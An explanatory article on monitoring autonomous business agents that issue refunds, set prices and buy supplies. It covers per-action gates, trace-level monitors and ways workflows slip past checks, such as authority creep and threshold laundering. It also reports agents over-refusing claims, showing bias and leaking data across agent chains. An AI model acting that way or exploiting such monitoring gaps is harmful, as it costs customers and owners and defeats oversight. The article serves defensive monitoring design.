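# Monitoring the Cumulative Effects of Decisions by Autonomous Business Agents

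## Business agents and the checks placed on their actions

A business agent is an AI system that takes commercial actions, such as changing a price or paying a refund, without a person approving each one. It is usually a language model connected to a firm's other software, so that it can read a customer's message, look up the order and send the money back. Firms that use these agents tend to check each action just before it takes effect. These checks are good at stopping a single bad action, such as a $5,000 refund on a $50 order. Monitoring for cumulative effects instead covers the combined result of hundreds or thousands of actions that each looked acceptable.

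### What an agent may do alone

An ordinary AI tool leaves the decision to a person. According to PYMNTS's *L’Oréal Cuts Customer Service Time 64% With AI* (2026), an adviser at the cosmetics company L'Oréal can send a customer a discount code by typing a prompt, a job that used to take about 15 screens and 10 minutes. The adviser still decides who gets a discount. If L'Oréal let the software make that decision, the software would be a business agent, even if the codes and the systems behind them stayed the same.

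*Business authority* is the set of commercial actions an agent may take alone and the limits on those actions. It can cover refunds, discounts, prices and orders. A single refund or discount usually goes to one customer. A new price applies to everyone who buys until the next change, and competitors may respond to it. An order commits the firm's money to a supplier and leaves the firm with goods it has to use or sell.

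Decagon, which builds customer-support agents, connects them to a client's account at the payments company Stripe with an API key, a secret code that one program presents to another. Stripe's *Decagon AI decreases costs for customer support operations by 65%* gives the example of an agent that cancels a subscription without passing the request to a person. The key gives the agent access to the account, but the firm must separately decide how much the agent may pay out and write that limit into a rule.

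Wrtn Labs, a software developer, describes its refund agent, Cyrano, which pays refunds itself rather than just filing requests for them, and hands a case to a person when necessary. According to the company, a refund used to take 15 minutes of work and the customer could wait up to three business days, while Cyrano finishes in under a minute and handles several requests at once. This speed also matters for monitoring, because an agent can issue many more refunds in a day than an employee can. At 15 minutes each, an employee can process 32 refunds in an eight-hour day. An agent that takes one minute per refund and runs around the clock could process 1,440, even one at a time, if that many customers asked.

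Other firms can buy much the same thing ready-made. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing company, offered voice agents that look up an order and process a refund in *Amazon Connect introduces agentic self-service* (2025). On 30 November 2026 it announced Resolutions, an agent that verifies the order, confirms that the wrong item arrived, produces a return address and issues the refund. *Amazon Connect Customer aims to fix complex problems now* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that this agent turns to a person only when the refund exceeds a limit the client firm has approved in advance, or when the case calls for human judgement. Clubic's French report on the same launch, *Avec l'IA d'Amazon, le service client devinera votre problème avant votre appel*, says the client also chooses how much freedom the agent has, from following a full script to deciding alone.

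Some firms have delegated a lot of work to AI and later taken some of it back. OpenAI once promoted an AI assistant from the payments company Klarna, partly for its work on refunds and returns. Clubic reports that Klarna returned to a mix of AI and human staff in 2025 after customers complained.

### From request to payment

Suppose a customer writes that a $60 lamp arrived broken and asks for the money back.

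The agent first collects the facts. DeepL, a translation company that also sells an agent for office work, describes how its agent does this for a subscription refund. The agent takes the key details from the support ticket, logs in to the account system through a browser as an employee would, finds the subscription, and fetches the dates and the plan from the billing system. It then compares them with the firm's written refund policy before any money moves.

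Next comes the request itself. Peng (2026), in *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems*, describes a request as a principal (the identity making it), an action, and the action's arguments, meaning its details. For the lamp it might look like this:

```
principal:  support agent
action:     refund
arguments:  customer 4127
            order 88310, placed by customer 4127
            amount $60
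```

A rule then reads the request. In many systems the rule sits in a *policy engine*, a program separate from the agent that compares requests with written rules and returns a decision. Peng's simplest example is a rule that denies any transfer above 10 credits. A refund version could read both the amount and the customer:

```
deny refund      when the customer did not place the order
escalate refund  when the amount is over $100
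allow refund     otherwise
```

Real rules often depend on other details. Under Anthropic's help page *Request a refund for a paid Claude plan*, Apple handles refunds for purchases made through its App Store, and customers cannot get a refund while they are disputing the payment with a bank. Customers request refunds in a support messenger where they can also chat with Fin, which Anthropic calls its AI support bot. The refund instructions do not specify whether Fin, a fixed rule or an employee decides who is eligible, so they are a better example of a refund rule than of an agent with authority.

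The rule produces one of three decisions: *allow* releases the payment, *deny* stops it, and *escalate* holds the request until a person has looked at it. Peng treats escalation as a pause rather than a final decision, since the person then allows or denies the request. The lamp request passes because the customer matches the order and $60 is under the limit, so the payment software sends the money.

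A design in Fortune (2026) for agents that shop on a customer's behalf puts the check at the checkout, where the retailer's system compares the proposed purchase with the customer's signed authorization. Because the check happens there, a ban on buying holds even if the agent has wider access to the account. The retailer's system then records the agent, the task, the rule, the time, the decision and the outcome.

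Some products have no separate rule at this point. In DeepL's description, the agent itself confirms that the customer is eligible, then returns to the billing system to start the cancellation and calculate the refund. A firm can add a pause for human approval. Without this or another control, the program that judged the claim also carries out the refund, so a customer can be paid on the basis of a misread policy. Peng makes a related point about prompts, the written instructions that a firm gives an agent. A firm can tell its agent to respect a budget, but the instruction alone does not block a payment that exceeds it.

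A separate rule does provide that barrier, at least for the amount. It would hold back a $600 refund however convincing the customer's story was. But it cannot check whether the lamp arrived broken, because the request contains only the agent's conclusion.

### Gates, monitors and the trace

The refund rule above is a *per-action check*, a test that uses only the details of the action being checked, not the actions that came before it. The result for the lamp refund is the same whether or not it follows 400 other refunds.

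The rule is also a *gate*, a check that can block an action or send it to a person. A *monitor* only observes. *Compositional Policy Violations* (Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction, treating a gate as a step in the work that can change what happens next and a monitor as a test that doesn't change the work. A monitor can raise an alarm, but the $60 may be gone by the time somebody reads it.

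Whether a test can stop an action does not depend on how much information the test uses. A supervisor who reviews last week's refunds one at a time and marks the doubtful ones is a monitor applying a per-action check. In *What guardrails are truly essential for safe autonomous refunds up to $200*, a developer seeking advice on Shopify's forum was considering two gates for a refund agent. One capped each refund at $200 or the value of the order, which requires only the details of that refund. The other paused the agent automatically after a streak of errors, which requires a record of earlier errors.

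That memory is the *trace*: the complete ordered record of an agent's actions and the state after each. For the start of a morning it might read:

| Time | Request | Decision | Refunded so far today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9:02 | $60, broken lamp | Allow | $60 |
| 9:05 | $35, missing mugs | Allow | $95 |
| 9:11 | $140, damaged chair | Escalate | $95 |

The last column is the state. A list of payments is not a trace, since a bank statement would show the two payments but omit the chair. A *trace-level monitor* is one whose verdict depends on the history of actions. It could use the whole table, whereas the refund rule checks the mugs using only the 9:05 request.

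Kurady and colleagues argue that almost all controls on AI agents check one step at a time. This may be slightly overstated, since Peng points to Omnigent, a tool for governing agents whose budget rules use the amount a user has already spent that day. But a limit on the size of a single action is much easier to build, because the request already includes the number to check.

### An invented shop

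The arguments are easier to follow with numbers attached, so imagine a small online shop that has given one agent authority over refunds, prices and supplies. The owner has set these limits:

| Action | Limit on one action | Limit for the day |
|---|---|---|
| Refund a customer | $100 per case | None |
| Change a price | None | 5% for each product |
| Buy supplies | $100 per purchase | $250 in total |

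The agent can pay refunds of up to $100 on its own, and larger ones go to the owner. A product priced at $20 at the start of the day may end it anywhere from $19 to $21. The buying limits come from Kurady and colleagues' example of a company that lets an agent buy office supplies.

The shop limits both single purchases and daily spending because an agent could overspend through many small orders. The law firm Mayer Brown, in *The Risks And Disputes That May Arise In Agentic AI* (2026), imagines an agent told to buy 10 chairs at $100 each that gets stuck in a loop and buys one chair 1,000 times. Each $100 order would satisfy the shop's limit on a single purchase, but the bill would come to $100,000 instead of $1,000. The daily limit would stop the agent after two chairs, because a third would bring the day's spending to $300.

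A per-action check can enforce either of the $100 limits, but the daily buying limit also requires the amount already spent that day, and the price limit requires the price at opening. The shop has to store both numbers and keep them correct. The owner has set no limit on how many refunds the agent pays or on how far a price may move over several weeks.

### When every action passes

A month could go badly even if the agent gets the owner's approval for every refund above $100, keeps every price within 5% of that day's opening price, and spends no more than $250 a day on purchases.

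The shop itself is the most obvious party to lose money, since it pays for the refunds and the supplies. Birnbaum (2026), in *Your Customers Just Got an AI Agent*, worries about customers using their own AI agents to press for refunds and credits that no human would have bothered to pursue. He thinks each request may well be legitimate, but that the volume hurts the business. His piece is opinion and its examples come from social media, so it is better evidence that the problem could occur than of its size.

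Customers also have a stake in the agent's decisions, even if they never ask for a refund. Mayer Brown raises the possibility that agents working for competing firms could learn to fix prices, so that buyers would pay more at all of them. Rivals also have a stake in whether the shop raises or lowers its prices. A month that suits the owner may therefore have gone badly for people who never dealt with the agent and whom none of the shop's four limits was written to protect.

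It is also unclear who would notice. The AWS launch included Manager Assist, a tool that answers managers' questions about support cases. In AWS's example, which Clubic recounts, the tool linked a jump in wrong-item returns to a warehouse staffing change that had led to bad labels. No single return would have revealed that link. But in the sample question Wheatley reports, the manager asks why such returns have spiked over the last week, and so already knows about the spike.

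AWS also introduced scores for individual agents, which help a firm find the ones that hand too many cases to people. An agent that approved every refund claim under $100 would do well on that measure, so the shop's owner would need another way to check whether the refunds made sense.

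## Kinds of harm that appear only across many decisions

The shop's owner capped each refund at $100 but set no daily limit, so the agent can pay 60 refunds of $50 in one day, $3,000 in total, without breaking a rule. Whether this harms the shop depends on why the claims came in. If a delivery van crashed, 60 customers may have broken parcels, in which case the shop owes them the money. If nothing unusual happened and the shop normally gets five valid claims a day, most of the $3,000 was probably paid by mistake.

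### What counts as cumulative harm

*Cumulative harm* is harm that a set of actions causes together although each action passes its own check. Almost every refund or order costs somebody money, so a definition of harm has to distinguish it from ordinary costs. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) defines an event as harming someone if it causes an outcome that is worse for them than an available alternative and also worse than a default value. *Counterfactual harm* (2022) defends a rival definition, which compares the outcome with what would have happened if the agent had taken a default action. Both definitions require somebody to choose the default. After the van crash, the shop could have saved $3,000 by refusing everyone, so an alternative was better for the shop. But the default here is to pay valid claims, as the shop expected to do, so the refunds did not harm it.

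For a business agent, a sensible default is the *baseline*, the rate or price that the owner would expect if the agent were behaving properly. A set of actions then causes cumulative harm to a person or group when:

- each action passes a correctly working check of that action alone;
- together the actions leave the person or group worse off than the baseline, and another course would have been better for them;
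- no single action would have done this by itself.

In a September 2026 paper on agent workflows, Kurady and colleagues define a slightly different concept, the *compositional policy violation*, in which every step satisfies the policy for that step but the sequence breaks a policy written for the whole. A limit is best understood as the owner's advance guess about where harm begins, so an agent can break one without causing harm. An agent that spends $270 on supplies the shop needed has broken a $250 limit, but the shop may be no worse off. Harm can also occur without a violation, as with the refunds, since the owner never wrote a policy on their total.

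### Totals and late additions

Suppose the owner has written down the $250 daily limit on supplies, but the software only checks that each purchase is under $100. The agent buys boxes, tape and paper for $90 each. All three purchases pass, and the day's spending comes to $270. Kurady and colleagues call this a *cumulative sum violation*. The parts can also be different kinds of things. In another of their examples, a loan applicant's income verification, requested amount and debt-to-income ratio each pass their own check, but the combined risk score is too high.

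US banking rules also address small amounts that add up. A bank must report cash transactions above $10,000. Under the *Aggregation* section of the Code of Federal Regulations, several transactions count as one if the bank knows that they are by or for the same person and that the cash in or the cash out totals more than $10,000 in one business day. FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial-crime agency, gives the example of someone who deposits $5,000 in one account and $6,000 in another on the same day. The deposits total $11,000, but neither account's total exceeds the threshold.

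A neighbouring section of the Code of Federal Regulations (2013) prohibits structuring, which includes splitting up transactions to evade the report. Kurady and colleagues cite the law on structuring as a precedent, but the aggregation rule is a closer match because it applies whatever the customer intended. The shop's agent may have ordered boxes, tape and paper separately because it detected each shortage at a different time, not to get around the $250 limit.

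A firm can also check the right total too early. In an insurance example from Kurady and colleagues, an account with more than $250,000 of losses in the last five years must go to an underwriting manager, who decides whether the insurer should offer cover. The first document shows losses of $210,000, so the account passes the check and moves toward an automatic quote. A second document then adds a valid $75,000 claim, bringing the total to $285,000, but the system does not repeat the check. Kurady and colleagues call this *threshold laundering*, although it can happen without anyone hiding anything. The same thing would happen in the shop if the agent approved $80 for a damaged lamp and a later step added $30 for return postage, taking the case past its $100 limit.

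Kurady and colleagues accept that running the check last solves the problem for one quantity, but argue that when a workflow has several, each settled at a different step, no single point is late enough to check them all. This seems too strong, since their own remedy is to recalculate the total just before the insurer commits. Their better point is that a late check needs the amounts from earlier steps, so it no longer relies on the details of one step alone.

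### Small price changes that compound

If the shop's agent raises a $20 product by the full 5% it is allowed each day, 15 days in a row, the final price is $20 × 1.05^15. The multiplier is about 2.08, so the product costs $41.58. The table compares this with a rise of 5% of the original price, or $1, each day:

| Days of increases | 5% of each day's opening price | 5% of the original $20 |
|---|---|---|
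| 1 | $21.00 | $21.00 |
| 5 | $25.53 | $25.00 |
| 10 | $32.58 | $30.00 |
| 15 | $41.58 | $35.00 |

Most of the increase would have happened even without compounding. The bigger problem is that the daily check uses a new starting price each morning, so it never compares $41.58 with $20. *AI Social Responsibility as Reachability* (2026) describes this as a general feature of systems that act repeatedly. Each action changes the conditions for the next one, so a system can satisfy every local constraint and still reach an unacceptable state.

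A rule that counts price increases over a longer period would catch the climb much sooner. California's Health and Safety Code, *Section 127677* (2022), applies to prescription drugs that cost more than $40 for a course of treatment. The manufacturer must notify purchasers if a new price increase, combined with those of the previous two calendar years, exceeds 16%. After three daily rises the shop's price would be up 15.8%, just under that limit. The fourth would take it to $24.31, up 21.6%. Even then, customers may not have been harmed, because the shop's supplier might have raised its own prices by as much.

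### Refusals that each have a good reason

Suppose that each month 200 of a shop's customers report broken goods without sending a photograph, and the shop's policy lets the agent either grant or refuse a refund. Employees used to refuse 40 of these claims, but the agent refuses 120. Each refusal is defensible because the photograph is missing. Yet 80 more customers a month go without a refund, and at $50 each they lose a total of $4,000. Nobody can identify those 80 customers, because the employees might have refused any one of the 120.

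Under some insurance laws, whether conduct is a violation can depend on how often it happens. The NAIC's *Unfair Claims Settlement Practices Act* (1997), a model law from the association of US state insurance regulators, lists conduct such as refusing claims without a reasonable investigation. An insurer commits an improper practice if it does any of these things flagrantly and in conscious disregard of the rules, or often enough that it appears to be a general business practice. An Oregon statute similarly prohibits insurers from refusing claims without just cause often enough to indicate a general practice. Evidence can include a substantial increase in complaints or lawsuits.

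These laws only partly fit the shop's case. They start with conduct that already looks bad in a single case, such as a refusal without just cause, but each of the agent's refusals has a cause. Complaints may also be a weak signal, because a customer who receives a plausible explanation might give up. The change from 20% to 60% is much better evidence that something is wrong, as long as the claims haven't become less believable.

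### Unequal treatment of customers

An agent can also keep the overall refusal rate at 20% while treating one group of customers worse than another. If two groups each make 100 claims without photographs, the agent might refuse 10 from the first and 30 from the second. The total is the same 40 refusals that the employees made, so a monitor that only counted refusals would detect nothing unusual.

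*A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (2026) gives the example of an AI travel agent that picks a flight with two stops over a direct one because of a stereotype about what the traveller would pay. The agent never states the assumption, and the flight might be a reasonable choice for somebody trying to save money. The audit gave agents everyday decisions to make for different personas and found 506 cases of implicit bias across all 17 areas of activity it covered. This is evidence that the problem is widespread in tests, but it doesn't measure how much a shop's customers are losing. The paper also notes that finding hundreds of cases does not establish which ones most deserve investigation.

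*FairFund-Bench* (2026) suggests that testing a model for bias with nearly identical customers who differ only in race or gender can make it look fairer than it is. In the study, 14 language models divided $10,000 among several claimants. When the group differences were obvious, the median model gave everyone the same amount in every test. When the claimants' situations also varied, which disguised the comparison, the median model split the money equally in only 2% of the tests on race and 28% of those on gender.

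Some of those unequal splits may have been fair, because the claimants now had different needs. But the researchers also compared the average amounts each group received, and concluded that the side-by-side tests had understated the disparities. They describe the overall bias as relatively small, though even a small bias could matter when an agent handles thousands of claims. A gap between groups in a shop's refund rates would still need investigation, since one group might buy more fragile goods.

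### Harm that several agents cause together

In April 2011 the asking price of an out-of-print biology book reached $23,698,655.93 on Amazon. The biologist Michael Eisen worked out why in *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (2011), a post archived in the AI Incident Database. Once a day, one seller's software set its price at 0.9983 times that of a rival. The rival's software then set its own price at 1.270589 times the first seller's, so each round multiplied the price by about 1.268. Neither rule would have caused the spiral if the other seller's price had stayed fixed.

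These were simple pricing rules rather than AI agents, and they probably did little harm, since used copies were available from $35.54. But they illustrate the effect of the shop's 5% limit. After the sellers corrected the problem, the higher price was $134.97. A climb from that price to the peak would have taken about 51 days under the sellers' daily repricing, and about 248 days with increases capped at 5% a day. The limit would have given people more time to notice the climb but would not have stopped it.

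Agents within a single firm can also cause this kind of harm. *OpenAgentFlow* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes an accounting agent that reads payroll data, a finance agent that uses the data in a budget report, and a sales agent that sends the report to a customer. Each agent does an ordinary job, but together they release private payroll information outside the company. Discrimination can arise in a similar way. *AgentFairBench* (2026) cites a simulation of credit scoring by several agents in which the group produced a bias that could not be attributed to any individual agent.

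Environmental regulators have had to decide whose actions to count when assessing cumulative harm. The Code of Federal Regulations (2011) defined an action's cumulative impact as its effect when added to other past, present and foreseeable actions, regardless of who carried them out. *Guidance for Preparers of Cumulative Impact Analysis*, from the transport department Caltrans, notes that those federal rules have been repealed. California has a similar definition in the California Code of Regulations' *Cumulative Impacts*, which covers projects that are individually minor but collectively significant. Counting everyone's actions makes sense for a polluted river and for a market in which several sellers' agents react to each other, but a shop usually has a complete record only of its own agent's actions.

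### When the facts change on the way to a decision

Kurady and colleagues sort compositional policy violations into four types. Two of them, cumulative sum violation and threshold laundering, involve a total that exceeds a limit. In the other two, the final decision-maker applies the right rule to information that earlier steps have altered.

*Authority creep* is their name for a series of authorized steps that together change who gets to make a decision. In their example, an insurer requires a human review of any application with at least three material exceptions, which are discrepancies or missing items that could affect the decision. The application starts with four:

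- an expired certificate;
- two locations that appear to share one address;
- an earlier loss that nobody has classified;
- a discrepancy in the building's floor area.

One step decides that the two locations are the same property and removes that exception, which leaves three. Another matches the loss to a claim already on file, which leaves two. A third decides that the difference in floor area is too small to matter, which leaves one. With only one exception left, the step that sends applications for review lets the case continue automatically. Together, the earlier steps determined whether a person would review the application, although none of them had the authority to decide that.

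The paper does not treat the correction of plain errors as authority creep. Removing a duplicate database record, for instance, doesn't count, because there is only one right answer. But if the two locations in the example really were one property and the loss was a duplicate, the application had only two genuine exceptions and did not need a review. The example works only if those removals were also judgement calls that could reasonably have gone the other way.

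In *context collapse*, repeated summaries remove information that a decision depends on. For example, an application contains five facts that together call for caution, including pending litigation and a $180,000 loss under investigation. Each step shortens the file for the next, and one of them keeps the loss but drops the words "under investigation". By the time the file reaches the underwriter, only one of the five facts is left, and she approves the application. Even a careful underwriter could make this mistake, because she never sees the other four facts.

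This also applies to the shop, where the owner reviews refunds above $100. If the agent summarizes a long exchange as "chair leg broke, customer wants $140", the owner won't know that the customer had been standing on the chair. Kurady and colleagues cite some evidence that summaries lose this kind of detail. In work by Lee and colleagues on AI summaries of financial material, facts that supply context fell from 25% of the source to 9% after one round of compression.

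| Type | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Authority creep | Several judgement calls change who gets to decide | Four exceptions become one, so nobody reviews the application |
| Threshold laundering | A total grows after the check on it | $210,000 passes, then a later document adds $75,000 |
| Cumulative sum violation | Nothing checks the total | Three $90 purchases exceed a $250 limit |
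| Context collapse | Repeated summaries remove important facts | The underwriter sees one of five warning signs |

The four types depend on a firm having a policy for the whole workflow, so they do not naturally cover the agent that refuses 60% of claims unless the shop has a rule about the refusal rate. The paper defines the types and describes a design for a detector, but reports no experiment. Its workflows are illustrations, and it leaves test environments and datasets for future research, so it provides no evidence of how common any of the four types is. Three of its four authors give email addresses at runctrl.ai, so they may have a commercial interest in monitoring tools, although the addresses alone do not establish that.

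### The no-culprit test

Suppose the shop's agent buys boxes for $95, tape for $95 and paper for $70. The total is $260, which is $10 over the daily limit. Whichever purchase comes last takes the total over the limit, but it is no worse than the other two.

Kurady and colleagues use this *no-culprit* property to distinguish a compositional violation from ordinary misbehaviour. In the insurance example, any one of the three removals alone would leave three exceptions, and the application would still go to a person. When all three run, the second reduces the count to two and the application avoids review, so which removal appears to be at fault depends on their order.

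A gate on the daily total would block the $70 paper order only because it came last, even if the shop needed paper most. The owner would do better to review all three purchases than to review the paper order alone.

Reordering doesn't work in every case. For example, the sales agent cannot send out a report containing payroll data until the finance agent has added the data. For a chain like this, it makes more sense to ask what would happen without each step. The leak doesn't happen if any of the three steps is removed, so each is necessary but none is sufficient.

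Several people or agents can be responsible for a harm that has no single culprit. *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making* (2026) describes a hypothetical company whose six factories discharge a pollutant into three lakes. An agent that controls all six can protect the fish by spreading the pollutant evenly, so it is responsible if they die. The company then divides the factories among three agents, which choose in two stages. At the second stage, two agents may each still be able to save the fish in a lake by sending their pollutant elsewhere. If neither does, both are responsible. On this view, responsibility depends on who could have prevented the harm. In the shop, that would often include the owner, who could have set a daily limit on refunds.

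### Other failures that look similar

An agent that pays 40 refunds of $150 without asking the owner has broken the same rule 40 times. This may cost a lot, but a check on any one of the refunds would have caught the violation. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) lists unlimited retries among the faults that well-meaning operators can introduce. If such a loop pays a customer's $60 refund ten times, the shop loses $540, but the second payment was already a mistake, so repetition increased the harm without creating it. A check that flags only payments over $100 would still miss this loop, just as it would miss Mayer Brown's chair-buying loop.

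The same paper mentions overly broad instructions, such as "resolve all complaints", which are more likely to lead to cumulative harm. An agent could follow that instruction by giving each unhappy customer a small refund that seems reasonable, until the refunds together cost more than resolving the complaints was worth.

A single irreversible action can cause harm that isn't cumulative. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) defines a class of actions that change something outside the agent, such as a financial ledger or a legal commitment, and that the agent cannot freely and instantly reverse by itself. Its examples include payments, refunds and orders. Most of these are harmless on their own. But if an agent signed a ten-year lease on a warehouse that the shop didn't need, that one action would do the damage, and a check could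 stop it without using the agent's history. Irreversibility also makes cumulative harm harder to undo, because a monitor that raises an alarm at the 60th refund cannot recover the previous 59.

Errors from simultaneous updates can also push a total past its limit. Suppose the agent has spent $170 on supplies and two $70 orders reach the check at the same moment. Each order is checked against the $170 total and allowed because it would bring spending to only $240, but together they bring it to $310. Programmers call this a *race condition*. If the orders had arrived one after the other, the second would have failed. The three $90 purchases are different because, with only a $100 check in place, they would pass however slowly the agent made them. Kurady and colleagues also stress that the violations they describe occur in workflows that run strictly one step at a time.

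### Hard cases for the definition

A clearance sale and a pricing failure can produce the same series of price changes. If the agent cuts the price of a $20 scarf by 5% a day for 15 days, the scarf ends up at $9.27. An owner who wanted to clear out the winter stock would expect the price to fall, and $9.27 is better than throwing the scarf away. An owner who had planned no sale could lose more than $10 on every scarf. A monitor needs to know whether a sale was planned to tell the two cases apart.

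Monitoring for harm to customers requires a different baseline. Suppose the agent raises the price of a $20 product to $41.58 over 15 days, then advertises it at half price, for $20.79. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2024) reports that the EU's Court of Justice ruled that traders must calculate advertised reductions from the lowest price they charged during a period of at least 30 days beforehand. That price would be $20 here, so the "half-price" product is 79 cents more expensive than it was before the increases. The European Commission's *Price Indication Directive* page lists gradual price reductions among the cases that have their own guidance. A gradual clearance needs separate treatment because, after the first day, the lowest recent price is already a sale price.

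Suppose the shop's manager gives $40 refunds in one month to 30 customers who missed the return deadline, for a total of $1,200. She has the authority to approve each one. If the owner had set aside $1,500 for goodwill, the refunds are a normal expense. If the owner expected only five, or $200, the other $1,000 may be cumulative harm, even if the manager meant well. The refunds could still prove a good investment if the customers come back and spend more, but the owner might not know that for months. An agent that treated the manager's decisions as precedents would increase the possible gain or loss, because it could offer the same exception to everyone who asked.

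An owner can also choose to lose money. To attract new customers, the shop might sell mugs for $2 below cost, with the owner expecting to sell 500 and lose $1,000. That loss is the baseline, so it isn't a harm to the owner. If the agent sells 5,000 mugs, the loss is $10,000, and the owner accepted only the first $1,000 of it. Writing down the accepted loss in advance helps, because after a bad month it is easy to claim that the whole loss was planned.

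The owner's consent also covers only the owner's money. If the owner learned that the agent was refusing 120 claims a month instead of 40, and let it continue because this saved $4,000, the customers would still not have agreed to the result.

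## Can a check on single actions detect cumulative harm?

The three $90 purchases of boxes, tape and paper are the easiest case to test because the owner set an exact daily limit of $250. A check on each order cannot reliably enforce that limit unless it also has information about what the agent bought earlier that day. This is true even if the check is a language model that reads each order closely and knows what a small shop needs.

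### The argument

The argument has two premises:

1. A per-action check gives the same request the same verdict, whatever came before it.
2. Some rules permit an action after one history and forbid the same action after another.

For any rule of this sort, a per-action check must give the wrong verdict after at least one of the histories. Making the check more accurate doesn't help, because the request doesn't contain the fact that distinguishes the two cases. Kurady and colleagues call this gap structural and say that no amount of calibration can close it. They mostly use insurance examples, but the $90 purchases are enough to prove the point.

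### A proof with three purchases

The daily rule permits any two of the purchases, since two cost $180. Suppose a per-action check never raises a false alarm, meaning it flags nothing on any day that satisfies the rule.

- On a day when the agent buys only boxes and tape, the check must stay silent on both.
- On a day when the agent buys only tape and paper, it must stay silent on the paper too.
- On a day when the agent buys all three, the check reads the same three requests. It stays silent on each of them, and the agent spends $270.

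So a check on single actions can't catch this violation without also raising false alarms. It would have to flag at least one of the purchases, such as the paper, and it would then flag the paper even on a day when the agent bought nothing else.

The proof holds even if the purchases differ and the check uses the supplier, the item and the time of day. It requires only that each purchase, with all its details, would have been fine alongside just one of the others.

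An owner who can tolerate some false alarms could have the check flag $90 purchases at random, but this separates bad days from good ones poorly. If the check flags each purchase 10% of the time, it raises an alarm on 27% of bad days, which have three purchases, and 19% of good days, which have two. At 50%, the figures are 88% and 75%. Whatever rate the owner picks, alarms are at most one and a half times as common on bad days as on good ones.

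A real check might do better than chance if single purchases contain clues. For example, if a third purchase usually comes late in the afternoon, a check that flags late orders will catch some of the overspending, along with many harmless orders. The proof doesn't rule out such clues, but it does mean the owner can't count on them.

### Which rules have this problem

A per-action check can enforce a rule exactly only if every combination of acceptable actions is also acceptable. An action counts as acceptable if it appears in at least one record that the rule permits. The owner can therefore test a rule by looking for a forbidden combination made up entirely of acceptable actions:

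| Rule | Forbidden combination of acceptable actions | Is a per-action check enough? |
|---|---|---|
| No purchase above $100 | None | Yes |
| No more than $250 a day on supplies | Three purchases of $90 | No |
| No product's price up more than 5% in a month | Rises of 4% in two different weeks | No |
| No more than one refund per order | The same $60 refund, paid twice | No |

The problem extends beyond cumulative harm. In the last row, the second request can look exactly like the first, so a check can detect the mistake only if it has a record of the first payment. Peng says that rules on refunds and payments may depend on refund history and duplicate-payment checks, among other things.

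The order of actions can matter as much as their total. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents*, describe an agent repairing a failed software release. The agent may select an unreviewed version of the program, record a review, and send customer traffic to that version, but it must not send the traffic before the review. They compare two records that both end with sending the traffic, only one of which includes the review. They prove that a control that uses only the current action and a fixed list of permitted actions cannot both keep the system safe and allow every action that would be safe alone.

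*Agent Control Protocol* (Fernandez, 2026) reports a test of the same idea, in which 500 financial requests, each valid by itself, went through two systems with identical risk scoring. The system without history approved all 500. The system with history approved two, began escalating requests after three actions, and denied them after eleven. Every request in this artificial workload had the same risk score, so the result illustrates the argument well but doesn't show how often real agents behave this way.

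### What a monitor with memory can enforce

The daily limit is easy to enforce once the software remembers what the agent has spent. Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), worked out which rules a mechanism can enforce by watching one execution, meaning one run of a program, and stopping it when it is about to break the rule. Any such rule must meet three conditions:

- It judges each run separately, without comparing it with other runs.
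- Once a run has broken the rule, nothing that happens later can repair it.
- Every violation becomes apparent after a finite number of steps.

Rules that meet all three are called *safety properties*. Roughly, they require that some bad thing never happens. If a run is one day of purchases, the $250 limit is a safety property. Access rules that depend on history are also safety properties (Basin, 2012).

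The second condition depends on how the owner words the rule. If the $250 limit applied to net spending at closing time, the agent could spend $270 by noon, return the paper in the afternoon and finish the day at $180. But a gate has to allow or block the third purchase before any return happens. Since the agent might never return the paper, the gate would have to block the purchase.

Schneider describes enforcement with a *security automaton*, a simple machine that stores a state and uses it to decide whether the next step may go ahead. For the shop's supplies it could be:

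```
at opening:        spent = 0

purchase of $x:    if x <= 100 and spent + x <= 250
                       allow it, and add x to spent
                   otherwise
                       stop it
```

After two $90 purchases the stored total is $180, so the machine stops the third. A per-action check is the same kind of machine with only one state, so it always gives the same verdict on a given purchase, whatever came before. It therefore can't enforce this rule, but it could if it also stored the running total.

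Even with memory, a gate can't enforce every rule. For example, the owner might want every valid refund claim to be paid eventually. No record can show a violation of this rule, because the money could always still arrive later. Changing "eventually" to "within 30 days" makes the rule a safety property, so a monitor can detect a breach on day 31. But a gate still can't prevent the breach, because the deadline will pass even if the gate stops the agent. Schneider raises the same problem with rules about how many seconds a user may wait for a resource. This matters for the agent that refuses 120 claims a month instead of 40, because blocking a refusal doesn't pay the customer.

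### Why equal treatment may be different

Schneider's first condition leaves out rules that compare one run with another. Clarkson and Schneider (2009) developed a theory for those rules in *Hyperproperties*. A *hyperproperty* is a property of the whole set of runs that a system can produce. One of their examples is a rule that the average response time must be below one second. A single slow run breaks this rule if the average is taken within each run. But if the average is taken over all runs, judging whether a slow run is acceptable requires knowing how fast the others were.

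Equal treatment of customers can take this form. If each claim, from the first message to the decision, counts as one run, the rule is that any two customers whose claims differ only in the customer's race must get the same decision. Breaking this rule takes two runs, one ending in a refund and the other in a refusal. A per-action check would miss the violation for the same reason that it misses the $270, because each decision would be acceptable if the other customer had received the same one.

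Clarkson and Schneider use the term *k-safety* for rules whose violations each involve at most *k* runs, so this is a 2-safety rule. They prove that a system satisfies a *k*-safety rule exactly when *k* copies of it, run side by side, satisfy a corresponding ordinary safety property. Bias tests that present an agent with two nearly identical customers use much the same idea.

Whether equal treatment needs this theory depends partly on what counts as a run. If the owner treats all of a month's claims as one long run, the two mismatched decisions are in the same record, and a monitor with enough memory can compare them. *Monitoring Robustness and Individual Fairness* (Gupta, 2025) describes a monitor that follows one long execution in this way and raises an alarm when two similar past inputs have led to dissimilar outputs. *Monitoring Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner, Hahn and colleagues, 2018)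 keeps the runs separate instead, and provides methods for comparing a fixed number of them in parallel or a growing series one after another.

The owner can't answer some questions about equal treatment from the record, such as whether a particular customer would have received a refund if she had belonged to another group. The record contains only the claims that customers actually made. The owner would have to run the agent again on a copy of her claim with the group changed, and probably more than once. A language model can give different answers to the same request, so if each version is run only once, a difference between the results might be chance.

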